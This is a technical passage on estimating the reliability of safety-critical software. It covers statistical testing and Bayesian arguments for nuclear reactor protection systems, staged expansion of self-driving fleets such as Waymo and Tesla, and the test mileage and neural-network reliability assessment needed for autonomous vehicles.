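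During the design assessment, EDF and its partner AREVA proposed to run 5,000 statistical tests on the protection system's equipment and to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as a research activity. The regulator, ONR, maintained in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it expected 50,000 tests, and asked the companies to analyse how many were reasonably practicable. It wanted the testing to begin after factory acceptance, on the final version of the software.

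With no failures, 5,000 tests support 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than about 1 in 1,100, but only 39% confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. With 50,000 failure-free tests, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound rises to 99.3%.

In March 2024, ONR inspected functional testing of the Hinkley Point C protection system at Framatome's test facility in Erlangen, Germany (ONR, 2024). The tests used the first version of the software, but the second is effectively the version for delivery to the site. Under ONR's rule about final software, the independent statistical tests would have to use the second version.

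### What regulators require now

Eleven nuclear regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR, publish a shared position on safety-critical software. The latest edition, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), requires "extreme caution" about any claim that a single software-based system has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. It recommends statistical testing where practicable, which most members support but not all apply systematically. It describes classical and Bayesian statistics as the two main ways to estimate reliability from the tests, and says they require similar numbers of tests.

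That is true of a uniform prior but not of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in which the number depends on the stated belief. ONR's test numbers come from the classical formula and involve no prior. No published licensing decision appears to rest on a CBI argument, although regulators have long combined the same two kinds of evidence informally. ONR accepts that strengthening one leg of the safety case may reduce what it requires of the other, as long as both are sound. CBI could show how large the reduction should be. If evidence from production and analysis supports a probability P0 that the system has no relevant fault, 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000 requires these numbers of tests:

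| P0 before testing | Failure-free tests required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67,900 |
| 50% | 45,900 |
| 70% | 37,500 |
| 90% | 24,000 |

The classical requirement of 46,000 tests is about right for an assessor who gives the system a 50% chance of being fault-free. Roughly halving the number of tests requires raising that probability, P0, to 90%, which is hard to justify with the evidence described earlier. A regulator with serious doubts about the production process would have grounds to ask for more than 46,000 tests.

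CBI could save more testing in probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the risk from a whole plant and normally uses best estimates instead of cautious bounds. ONR suggests 50% confidence for this purpose, which requires about 7,000 failure-free tests for a pfd of 1 in 10,000. But the plant calculation needs the average pfd, which a bound held with 50% confidence does not provide. Under a uniform prior, the average after 7,000 tests is about 1 in 7,000. With a P0 of only 21%, CBI guarantees an average of at most 1 in 10,000 after the same number of tests. A research report for ONR has recommended new guidance on how confidence-building measures can support best estimates for software.

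### Why multiplying two failure probabilities is unsafe

Reactors often have two protection channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. This 1-out-of-2 system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Multiplying the channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) gives the system's pfd only if the channels fail independently. Two independent channels, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, would have a combined pfd of 1 in a million.

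Multiplying the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) is valid only if the channels fail independently, but they may fail together because some demands are harder than others for any developer. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that separate teams build the two channels. Each team's program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one, so each channel has an average pfd of 1 in 1,000. Both channels fail on a hard demand with probability 1 in 100, so the pair fails on 1 demand in 10,000 on average, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the pfds.

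Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for the average probability that both channels fail:

pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θA, θB).

Here θA and θB are the difficulty of a demand for each channel, defined as the probability that a program from that channel's development process fails on it. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both. It falls if the channels use different measurements or methods, but nobody has found a simple way to put an upper limit on it.

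ONR calls it an open question whether engineers can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). The research it cites includes a 2013 paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo, in which the assessor states a probability that the channels are "not worse than independence". When the claimed pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and failure could cause a large release of radioactivity, ONR expects the second system to be simple and hardware-based. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case after detailed study. The international task force forbids claiming high reliability by combining several weak systems, such as using four with a pfd of 1 in 10 instead of one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000.

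### Using a channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem when one channel is simple enough that it may be fault-free. Channel A can be complex and have a pfd of pA. Channel B has a probability pB of containing at least one relevant fault, so pB is 1 − P0 for that channel. Their argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it has a fault.
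3. In the worst case, a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails. The system's pfd is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B has a fault.
4. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If pA is known, learning that B is faulty does not change the chance that A fails on a random demand.

It follows that

system pfd ≤ pA × pB.

The last step would not work with B's pfd in place of pB. If B fails on a particular demand, that demand is probably difficult, so A is more likely to fail too. The mere existence of a fault somewhere in B provides no such information about the demand.

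Channel B counts as fault-free only if it cannot fail on any real demand, so a proof that it matches its specification is not enough. The channels also need to share as little equipment as possible, because the formula does not cover the failure of a shared sensor or of the mechanism that combines their outputs.

In reality, nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect the same misunderstanding in B. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. If this accounts for all the dependence between the beliefs, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

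C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values of pA and pB when there is no common fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB. The system's failure probability is then about 1 in 50,000, half of it from the common faults.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 showed how a shared mistake can defeat separate protections. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. The fuel-control computer rated healthier by the system could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure.

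The value of C limits the reliability claims the method can support. Reducing PA and PB to 1 in 10,000 each makes their product 1 in 100 million, but the system's failure probability stays at about 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times the requirement for Sizewell B and 10,000 times the claim for the British EPR. Littlewood and Rushby think a much lower probability of common faults is plausible, but they chose 1 in 100,000 to allow for other links between the beliefs. They based this choice on judgement rather than test data, following the limits that British assessors place on reliability claims.

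*Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) examines a similar argument for a channel B that is only nearly fault-free. Suppose that, with probability 1 − pB, channel B has a pfd no greater than a tiny value ε. The system's pfd is then at most pA × pB + ε. For a pA of 1 in 1,000, a pB of 1 in 100 and an ε of 1 in 10 million, this bound is only 1% higher than it would be if ε were zero.

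Adding a second channel also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely, because either channel can shut the reactor down. ONR treats these shutdowns as events that could start an accident, so the second channel must rarely cause them.

### Partial confidence in each channel

In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) replace the allowance for linked beliefs with a worst-case calculation. The assessor states a bound yA on pA with doubt xA, and a bound yB on pB with doubt xB, but does not specify how the two beliefs are related.

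If both bounds are correct, the system's pfd is at most yA × yB. In the worst case, the two bounds are never both wrong, and the probability that at least one is wrong is xA + xB. The assessor can therefore claim a pfd of at most yA × yB with confidence 1 − (xA + xB). For example, 95% confidence that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confidence that pB is below 1 in 100 give 90% confidence that the system's pfd is below 1 in 10 million.

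The same beliefs give a much weaker result for the chance of failure on the next demand. The worst case is now that the doubts overlap as much as possible and that, when both bounds are wrong, the system always fails. If xA is no greater than xB, the average pfd is at most

yA yB (1 − xB) + yA xB + (1 − yA) xA.

With the figures above, this is about 0.05, almost exactly the 5% doubt. As with a single system, the bound on the average is never lower than the doubt unless the assessor can limit how bad the system could be. If the assessor is also certain that pA is at most 1 in 1,000 and pB at most 1 in 10, the worst-case average falls to 0.0000051. The paper gives 0.00001 for this example, but its formula produces the lower figure.

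Assessors sometimes choose pessimistic figures for both channels and multiply them, hoping that the pessimism will compensate for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate how much pessimism is enough to cover dependence between the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB. If the assessor adds one standard deviation to the mean of each, the product of the two sums is an upper bound on the system's mean pfd, however strong that dependence is.

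Suppose channel A passes 4,602 tests without failure and the assessor starts from a uniform prior. The average and standard deviation of pA are then both 0.000217. If the average and standard deviation of pB are both 0.01, the bound is 0.000434 × 0.02, or 0.0000087, which is four times the product of the averages. The assessor doesn't need a separate figure for C, but has to include the possibility of common faults in both distributions.

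### What a black-box test leaves out

An assessor could instead test the two channels together and record only whether the whole system fails. All the methods for a single system would then apply. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, showed that this black-box approach can mislead because it ignores failures of one channel when the other works. Their alternative records, for each demand, whether both channels fail, only A fails, only B fails, or neither fails.

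In one example, the assessor knows from long use that A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and B a pfd of 0.0005. The system's pfd could be anything from zero to 0.0005, and the assessor considers all these values equally likely. In 10,000 tests, A fails 10 times and B fails 5 times. The table shows the median estimate of the system's pfd, in failures per million demands.

| Demands on which both channels fail | Black-box estimate | Two-channel estimate |
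|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 155 | 120 |
| 3 | 300 | 283 |
| 5 | 375 | 440 |

If the channels never fail together, the black-box estimate is too pessimistic because it leaves out 15 occasions on which one channel worked when the other failed. If A fails every time B does, the estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out evidence that the channels tend to fail on the same demands.

The black-box method can be too optimistic even when the system has never failed. In another example, with uncertain channel pfds, channel A fails 20 times and channel B 15 times in 4,000 tests, but never on the same test. The black-box method gives 95% confidence that the system's pfd is below 0.0005, while the two-channel model gives a bound of 0.00067. Based on the prior, the assessor had expected about 27 failures of A and 20 of B. With fewer failures, the tests gave fewer chances to see one channel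 work when the other failed, so the evidence that they fail on different demands is weaker.

The two-channel model gives an absurd result when neither channel fails, which is the desired outcome of a licensing test. With the known pfds from the first example, 10,000 failure-free tests raise the median estimate of the system's pfd from 250 to 420 per million. Because the model treats the channel pfds as certain, it can fit the lack of failures only if the channels usually fail together, which reduces the number of demands with any failure.

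A full analysis avoids that assumption but needs a joint prior for the probabilities that A fails, that B fails, and that both fail. The Dirichlet distributions, the most convenient standard family of priors, do not help because they always give the same two-channel estimate as the black-box analysis. Littlewood and Rushby's bound needs no prior for joint failures, so an assessor can estimate A's pfd from statistical tests and the probability that B is fault-free from B's simplicity and analysis of its design.

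## Expanding a vehicle fleet on the strength of safe operation

Developers can test a reactor protection system on more demands than it will ever face in service, but a successful model of self-driving vehicle will soon drive much further than it did in any test. Its developers therefore start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this practice "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen level of risk. The term is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics, which means resampling data.

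The calculation predicts the absence of "mishaps". The assessor decides what counts as a mishap, which could be a fatal accident, any collision, or a dangerous manoeuvre. Only mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving system count, so those caused by a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness do not.

### The confidence horizon

As derived earlier, the guaranteed probability of no mishap depends only on P0, the prior probability of fault-freeness, and on k, the ratio of future to past operation. Once the assessor has chosen a required probability, P0 therefore determines how large k can be. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that meets the requirement:

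confidence horizon = k × past operation.

The table gives some of the values that Bishop and colleagues calculated.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P0 needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | P0 needed for 95% | P0 needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
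| 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

With a P0 of 0.92 and a required probability of 95%, k is 5. In Strigini's example, one vehicle runs for a year without a mishap, which allows five more vehicle-years, such as five vehicles for one year. If those also pass without a mishap, the total is six vehicle-years, which allows 30 more. In yearly stages, the fleet could grow from 1 vehicle to 5, 30 and then 180, with 95% confidence at the start of each new stage.

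With a P0 of 0.92, the chance of any mishap in the whole programme is at most 8%, however many stages it has, because a fault-free system never has a mishap. But the first stage, the pilot, has no operating record behind it, so the stated belief guarantees only a 92% chance of no mishap, which is less than the required 95%. The pilot therefore needs other protection, such as a safety driver or evidence that limits how dangerous a faulty vehicle could be.

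Developers with little prior confidence can still use the method, but they have to expand very slowly. To keep 95% confidence with a P0 of 0.07, they can drive only one further mile for every 25 already driven. In another of Strigini's examples, P0 is 0.1 and a fleet has driven 6.5 million miles without a fatality. The bound puts the probability that the next 65,000 miles will also be free of fatalities at 98.9%, not the 99.9% on Strigini's slide.

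### From miles to months

A regulator who authorises a fleet for a year needs the horizon in calendar time. If the number of vehicles and their use stay constant, operation is proportional to time, so the horizon is k times the time elapsed. With k = 5, two months without a mishap justify the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot, and five years without one justify the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

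A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory delivers r vehicles a month, all of which enter service at once and drive the same amount. After t months the fleet has rt vehicles, and their total operation is rt²/2 vehicle-months. The horizon lasts for a further h months, until the total reaches k + 1 times its present value:

r(t + h)²/2 = (k + 1) × rt²/2.

The production rate cancels out, which leaves

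h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

For k = 5, the horizon is 1.45 times the elapsed time, so one year of production without a mishap gives 95% confidence in about the next 17 months. For k = 10, the multiple is 2.32. The formula leaves out the pilot vehicles, whose contribution soon becomes negligible.

With exponential growth, the horizon stays the same however long the fleet has run. If total operation doubles every year, the horizon in years is the base-2 logarithm of k + 1, or about 2.6 years for k = 5. Faster growth shortens the horizon.

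A sudden rise in production also shortens the horizon. After five years of steady production with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. It drops to 5.8 years if the company then opens a second, identical factory, and to 4.5 years if it quadruples production. The vehicles are no less safe, but a larger fleet uses up the same amount of justified operation sooner. After the fourfold increase, the horizon takes three years to return to 7.2 years.

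If the company plans the increase in advance, the horizon should shorten earlier, as soon as it reaches the date of the increase. In this example, that happens about two years after production begins, three years before the new factories open. A regulator who calculates the horizon from the current production rate, without asking about expansion plans, would overestimate it.

The horizon lengthens again when the fleet matures. Once new vehicles only replace retired ones, the calendar multiple gradually rises back towards k.

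### Vehicles on a closed site

Bishop and colleagues first apply the method to vehicles with a limited task in a controlled environment, such as heavy trucks in an open-cast mine. They assume a P0 of 0.92, which could be plausible if a simple safety monitor can stop the vehicle and engineers have thoroughly verified that monitor for every hazard on the site.

Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, giving 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months. The five vehicles alone would take ten years to use this up, but at month 24 the factory starts to add ten vehicles a month. After h more months, the pilot vehicles will have contributed 5h vehicle-months and the new ones 5h², so the horizon ends when

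5h + 5h² = 600.

The solution is about 10.5 months. The horizon falls to just under ten months over the next few weeks, then grows as the larger fleet accumulates its own operating record.

If the owner considers ten months too short, the factory can start more slowly. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if it adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. But the site then has 41 vehicles at month 36 instead of 125.

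Production continues until about year 16, and each vehicle works for 25 years. By about year 13, the fleet has completed one-sixth of its lifetime operation, so with k = 5 the owner can be 95% confident that the fleet will never have a mishap. The owner can be this confident about the fleet's whole working life because the fleet is small, its task doesn't change, and P0 is already 0.92 at the start.

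### Test vehicles on public roads

P0 is negligible for cars that will carry the public on ordinary roads, so Bishop and colleagues' second example starts from a weaker belief. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 per 100 million kilometres. Developers might base this belief on simulation, laboratory tests and closed-track driving. The assessor also requires a 90% chance of no accident during the test phase. Treating the 80% as if it were P0 gives k = 3.

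One test vehicle drives for a month without an accident, which allows three vehicles to drive for the next month. After that month, the record is four vehicle-months, which would allow 12 vehicles, but the developers choose nine. After the third month, the record is 13 vehicle-months and the horizon is 39 vehicle-months. The nine vehicles can therefore continue for another 4.3 months with at most a 10% chance of an accident. The paper mistakenly has "90%" at one point in this example.

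Treating the 80% as P0 ignores the small accident rate that the vehicles may have even if the assessor's belief is correct. At 10,000 kilometres a month per vehicle, this rate adds at most 1% to the risk over 100 vehicle-months. The exact bound for a nearly fault-free system, given earlier, is an 89.4% chance of completing the 39 vehicle-months without an accident, so the approximation has little effect on the result.

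This approach fails at the scale of a commercial fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). If each drove 10,000 kilometres a month, the fleet would complete 100 vehicle-months in about 18 hours. Over 100 million kilometres, the stated belief cannot guarantee more than a 37% chance of no accident, however good the record. To go further, the developers would need evidence for a much lower accident rate.

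In the example, the stated belief also fails to justify the first month of driving, because it guarantees only about an 80% chance of no accident and the assessor requires 90%. A backup claim that the accident rate is certain to be at most 1 in a million kilometres would meet this requirement. It would reduce the worst-case chance of an accident in the first month from 20% to 0.2%.

### Koopman's objection

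Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that bootstrapping of this kind exposes the public to undue risk. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he raises this objection to fleet expansion based on accident-free test mileage, to arguments that a vehicle is "probably perfect", and to phased releases of software updates. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that testing a vehicle's safety on public roads with no driver inside is unsafe, and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

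The mathematics supports Koopman's position on relying on mileage alone. If P0 is below 1%, then even at 90% confidence a fleet can drive less than one further mile for every 25 already driven, which is too slow for any company to build a business. Faster growth depends on prior confidence, which may be wrong. If developers state a P0 of 0.92 when the evidence supports only 0.6, the worst-case chance of a mishap within the horizon is 27% instead of 5%. Other road users bear that risk, and a record without mishaps so far would not reveal the mistake.

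Koopman proposes to bootstrap on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) ties each safety case to a specific use in a specific environment. Developers attach a measurable indicator to each claim in the case. Examples in Koopman's slides (2021) include how often the vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how long it follows other vehicles too closely, how often its sensors miss an object, and how many defects maintenance inspections find. These events are much more common than crashes, so developers can discover that a claim is false before anyone is hurt.

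*Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) presents an approach that Koopman's later slides divide into engineering rigour, validation, feedback from the field and safety culture. A single incident does not necessarily invalidate the safety case, whereas one mishap invalidates an argument that rests on P0 alone. In another blog post, Koopman advises checking the whole fleet's history to see whether the incident was the one in 100 million that the safety case allowed for, or part of a trend.

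Bishop and colleagues consider their method compatible with this approach. They point out that indicators such as near misses are useful for prediction only if someone can establish how they relate to accidents. A good safety case would also justify P0, as their formula requires.

The remaining dispute is whether a probability that nobody can check justifies taking the driver out. Koopman's caution seems right. The horizon is more convincing as a reason to limit growth than as a reason to permit it. If a company plans to expand beyond the horizon that follows from its own stated confidence, a regulator can reject the plan without deciding whether that confidence is justified.

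### Staged deployment in 2025 and 2026

The formulas hold only if the developers can justify their prior confidence, the vehicle and its environment stay the same, and no mishap occurs. Bishop and colleagues expect closed-site vehicles to meet these conditions more easily than cars on public roads. Waymo and Tesla have both expanded in stages, but under quite different conditions.

Waymo's operating environment keeps changing. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 US cities and prepares for each expansion with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 it was adding that coverage in five areas within a week. The existing record applies to the new streets only if they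 are no more dangerous than the old ones, which requires separate evidence.

A change in the mix of driving conditions can raise the estimated accident risk even when the fleet has had no accidents. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an example with five driving conditions, in which an assessor expects the most dangerous one to account for 10% of miles. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. The estimated risk falls in every condition, but dangerous miles now seem more common than the assessor expected. With Popov's starting figures, the average probability of an accident per mile rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245.

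An assessor who records only the total mileage would miss this and become more confident. Popov finds that conservative Bayesian inference is slightly more optimistic than this detailed model when there have been no accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, it is so pessimistic that Popov considers it of no practical use.

Waymo encountered an unfamiliar condition on freeways, even though it had driven on them for years before offering public freeway rides in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because some had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all of the recalled vehicles had the fault. When vehicles share the same software, adding more of them gives a fault more opportunities to cause an accident.

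On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another was involved in an incident with highway patrol cars. On 11 November, California called the company's driverless vehicles an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all its freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

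Waymo's record therefore still counted as free of mishaps if only collisions count, but not if potential accidents do. Bishop and colleagues say that a safety assessment would normally use potential accidents, but that assessors may have to use serious accidents instead because those are reliably logged. California treated the incidents as a failure of the safety argument for freeways, while Waymo continued to operate on ordinary streets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Strigini had warned that a developer who bootstraps confidence could still face this kind of grounding if the prior confidence proves badly wrong.

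The software changes too, and a correction may not work. The Californian regulator said the construction-zone incidents had recurred despite earlier corrective action. In late 2025, Waymo corrected software that had let its vehicles pass stopped school buses. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into that correction on 6 November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

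After a change like this, the old record counts only as far as the developers can show that the new version is no worse. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a system based on machine learning may make its failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement.

Waymo also plans the kind of sudden growth that shortens a horizon. DiMauro reports a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives a figure of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If the fleet grows steadily between these dates and each vehicle drives the same amount, a horizon that would last 4,000 vehicles for 14 months would last the growing fleet about six and a half months.

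In July 2026, Tesla publicly cited more than 380,000 miles of unsupervised driving with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). With a P0 of 0.9, that record would give 95% confidence in another 1.14 million miles without a notable incident, but only 76,000 miles with a P0 of 0.5. The mileage doesn't show which P0 is right, and Tesla needs to have defined "notable" before it counted incidents.

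The record also predates the commercial service of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the service began in Austin on 3 September with a small number of vehicles, and that Tesla planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. Cybercabs were in eight crashes in the next two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service, with the Cybercab moving at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during higher-speed trials with a test driver. An assessor could continue the bootstrapping argument if only injuries in driverless service counted as failures, but not if every collision did.

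Tesla was also aiming to sell Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). Private owners may use the vehicles in places and conditions that the company's own service has avoided, so even a long clean record in Austin could be a poor sample of future driving.

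## How much testing machine-learning systems need

Staged growth limits the risk that each new stage adds, but it does not show how a self-driving car compares with a human driver. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that comparison would take. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A car with the same rate would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatality. By the classical test, 275 million fatality-free miles therefore give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average driver.

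A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

### Adding prior confidence to the mileage

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to the same question, and Zhao and colleagues extended the work a year later. They treat each mile as a demand, so the unknown pfd becomes the probability of a fatality per mile. The assessor supplies four numbers:

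- ε, the engineering goal, which is a very low fatality rate that the developers tried to achieve
- θ, the prior confidence that the car meets this goal
- a floor under the possible rates, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software
- p, the bound that the regulator requires.

Suppose the cars have k fatalities in n miles. If the true rate is x, the probability of that record is proportional to

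L(x) = x^k (1 − x)^(n−k).

According to the theorem, the worst-case prior has only two points, and the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most p is

θL(x1) / [θL(x1) + (1 − θ)L(x3)].

The point x1 is where L is lowest between the floor and the goal, so that the record supports a good car as little as possible. The point x3 is where L is highest among values above p, so that the record counts against a bad car as little as possible. As before, the guaranteed confidence is zero if p is stricter than the goal.

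Without a fatality, L falls steadily as x rises, which puts x1 at ε and x3 just above p. The mileage needed for confidence c is then

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the numerator is ln 2.11, or 0.747, and the formula gives 69 million miles. The table compares this with other ways of reaching 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

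| Method | Fatality-free miles required |
|---|---|
| CBI with 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Bayesian inference with the Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| Classical test | 275 million |
| CBI with 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

A prior confidence of about 50% makes CBI as demanding as the classical test, much as in the reactor example. To justify a prior confidence of 90%, Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The monitor also gives a reason to treat the accident rate as roughly constant while the learned driving software changes. They call the constant rate only a first approximation, because each change to the driving software also changes the situations in which the monitor must act.

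### Priors that only look cautious

Here too, the uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the classical test. Under this prior, the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver is only 1 in 92 million before any driving. An assessor with this prior seems far more pessimistic than one who is 10% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, yet needs 200 million fewer miles. A short test rules out most of the failure rates that are likely under the uniform prior.

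The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that some guidance for regulators suggests, gives the car about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being as safe as a human driver. It requires even fewer miles than the uniform prior. Neither prior is based on evidence about a real vehicle.

Zhao and colleagues' warning against using a worst-case prior derived for a different question applies here too. If an assessor has 90% prior confidence in the goal and uses the worst-case prior for the average fatality rate, 100 million fatality-free miles would make them certain that the car is as safe as a human driver. The correct worst-case confidence is 96.4%.

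### What one fatality costs

A fatality greatly increases the required mileage. Suppose a car has a fatal accident just after reaching 95% confidence with 69 million fatality-free miles. With the floor of 1 in 10^15 per mile that Zhao and colleagues use, the formula gives a total of about 1.56 billion miles to restore that confidence. With a uniform prior, the total is about 435 million.

Most of the increase comes from the floor. The stated belief allows a good car to have a rate as low as 1 in 10^15. A fatality at that rate is almost impossible, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. With a floor of 1 in 10^12, the total drops to about 920 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the rate is no lower than the engineering goal, it drops to about 500 million.

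The gap between CBI and the uniform prior widens as fatalities accumulate. For a required rate 20% below the human one and a record with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues find that CBI requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior. They defend the larger figure on grounds of public safety. That defence is weaker when the figure depends on a floor that the assessor chose without much evidence. An assessor who expects some accidents should state beliefs about how far below the goal a good car's rate could lie.

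### Why disengagements do not measure safety

Fatalities are too rare to guide everyday development, so researchers have also studied disengagements, in which control passes from the car to a human safety driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing in California. Waymo published only monthly totals, so the researchers simulated the distances between individual events. The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected for each model's past errors, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

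Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and a trusting one may miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, drivers may pay less attention and react more slowly, so disengagements can fall more than the danger does. Judging companies by this number would also encourage them to reduce disengagements instead of accidents.

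Even a growth model that has been accurate so far can be wrong about the latest update. If the update made the car much more dangerous, the model would keep forecasting the old trend until the next failure. The past trend gives the least information about the newest version, which is the one a safety decision concerns.

### Mileage and crashes by 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Their test also requires that there be no fatalities, which cannot be checked from Waymo's headline figures because they combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, and mostly while running a public service. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could have this evidence before release.

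Crashes that cause serious injury or death are common enough among human drivers to give a clearer result. Waymo reports 0.01 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. The published reductions imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the rate has been constant, three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a classical 95% upper limit of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the benchmark. Waymo compiled the comparison itself and adjusted the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark leaves out freeways.

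The same data show how much the floor matters in CBI. If an assessor had 90% prior confidence that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was at most a tenth of the benchmark, a floor of one serious crash in 10^15 miles would guarantee only about 84% confidence that Waymo at least matches human drivers, despite the large difference in crashes. A floor that low makes no sense here, because other drivers cause some of these crashes. With a floor of one serious crash in a billion miles, the guaranteed confidence is practically 100%.

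### Neural networks as components

Many vehicles use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, signals or obstacles. A network learns from examples and stores what it learns in a very large number of numerical settings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) points out that if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the faulty line of code and correct it. Some mistakes will always remain. The assessor therefore cannot include a belief that the network is fault-free in the assessment, and has to estimate how often it fails.

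For a network that classifies images, one demand is one image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is small enough that all its inputs should receive the same label. The failure probability is then

Σ (share of real inputs in the cell) × (proportion of the cell that the network misclassifies).

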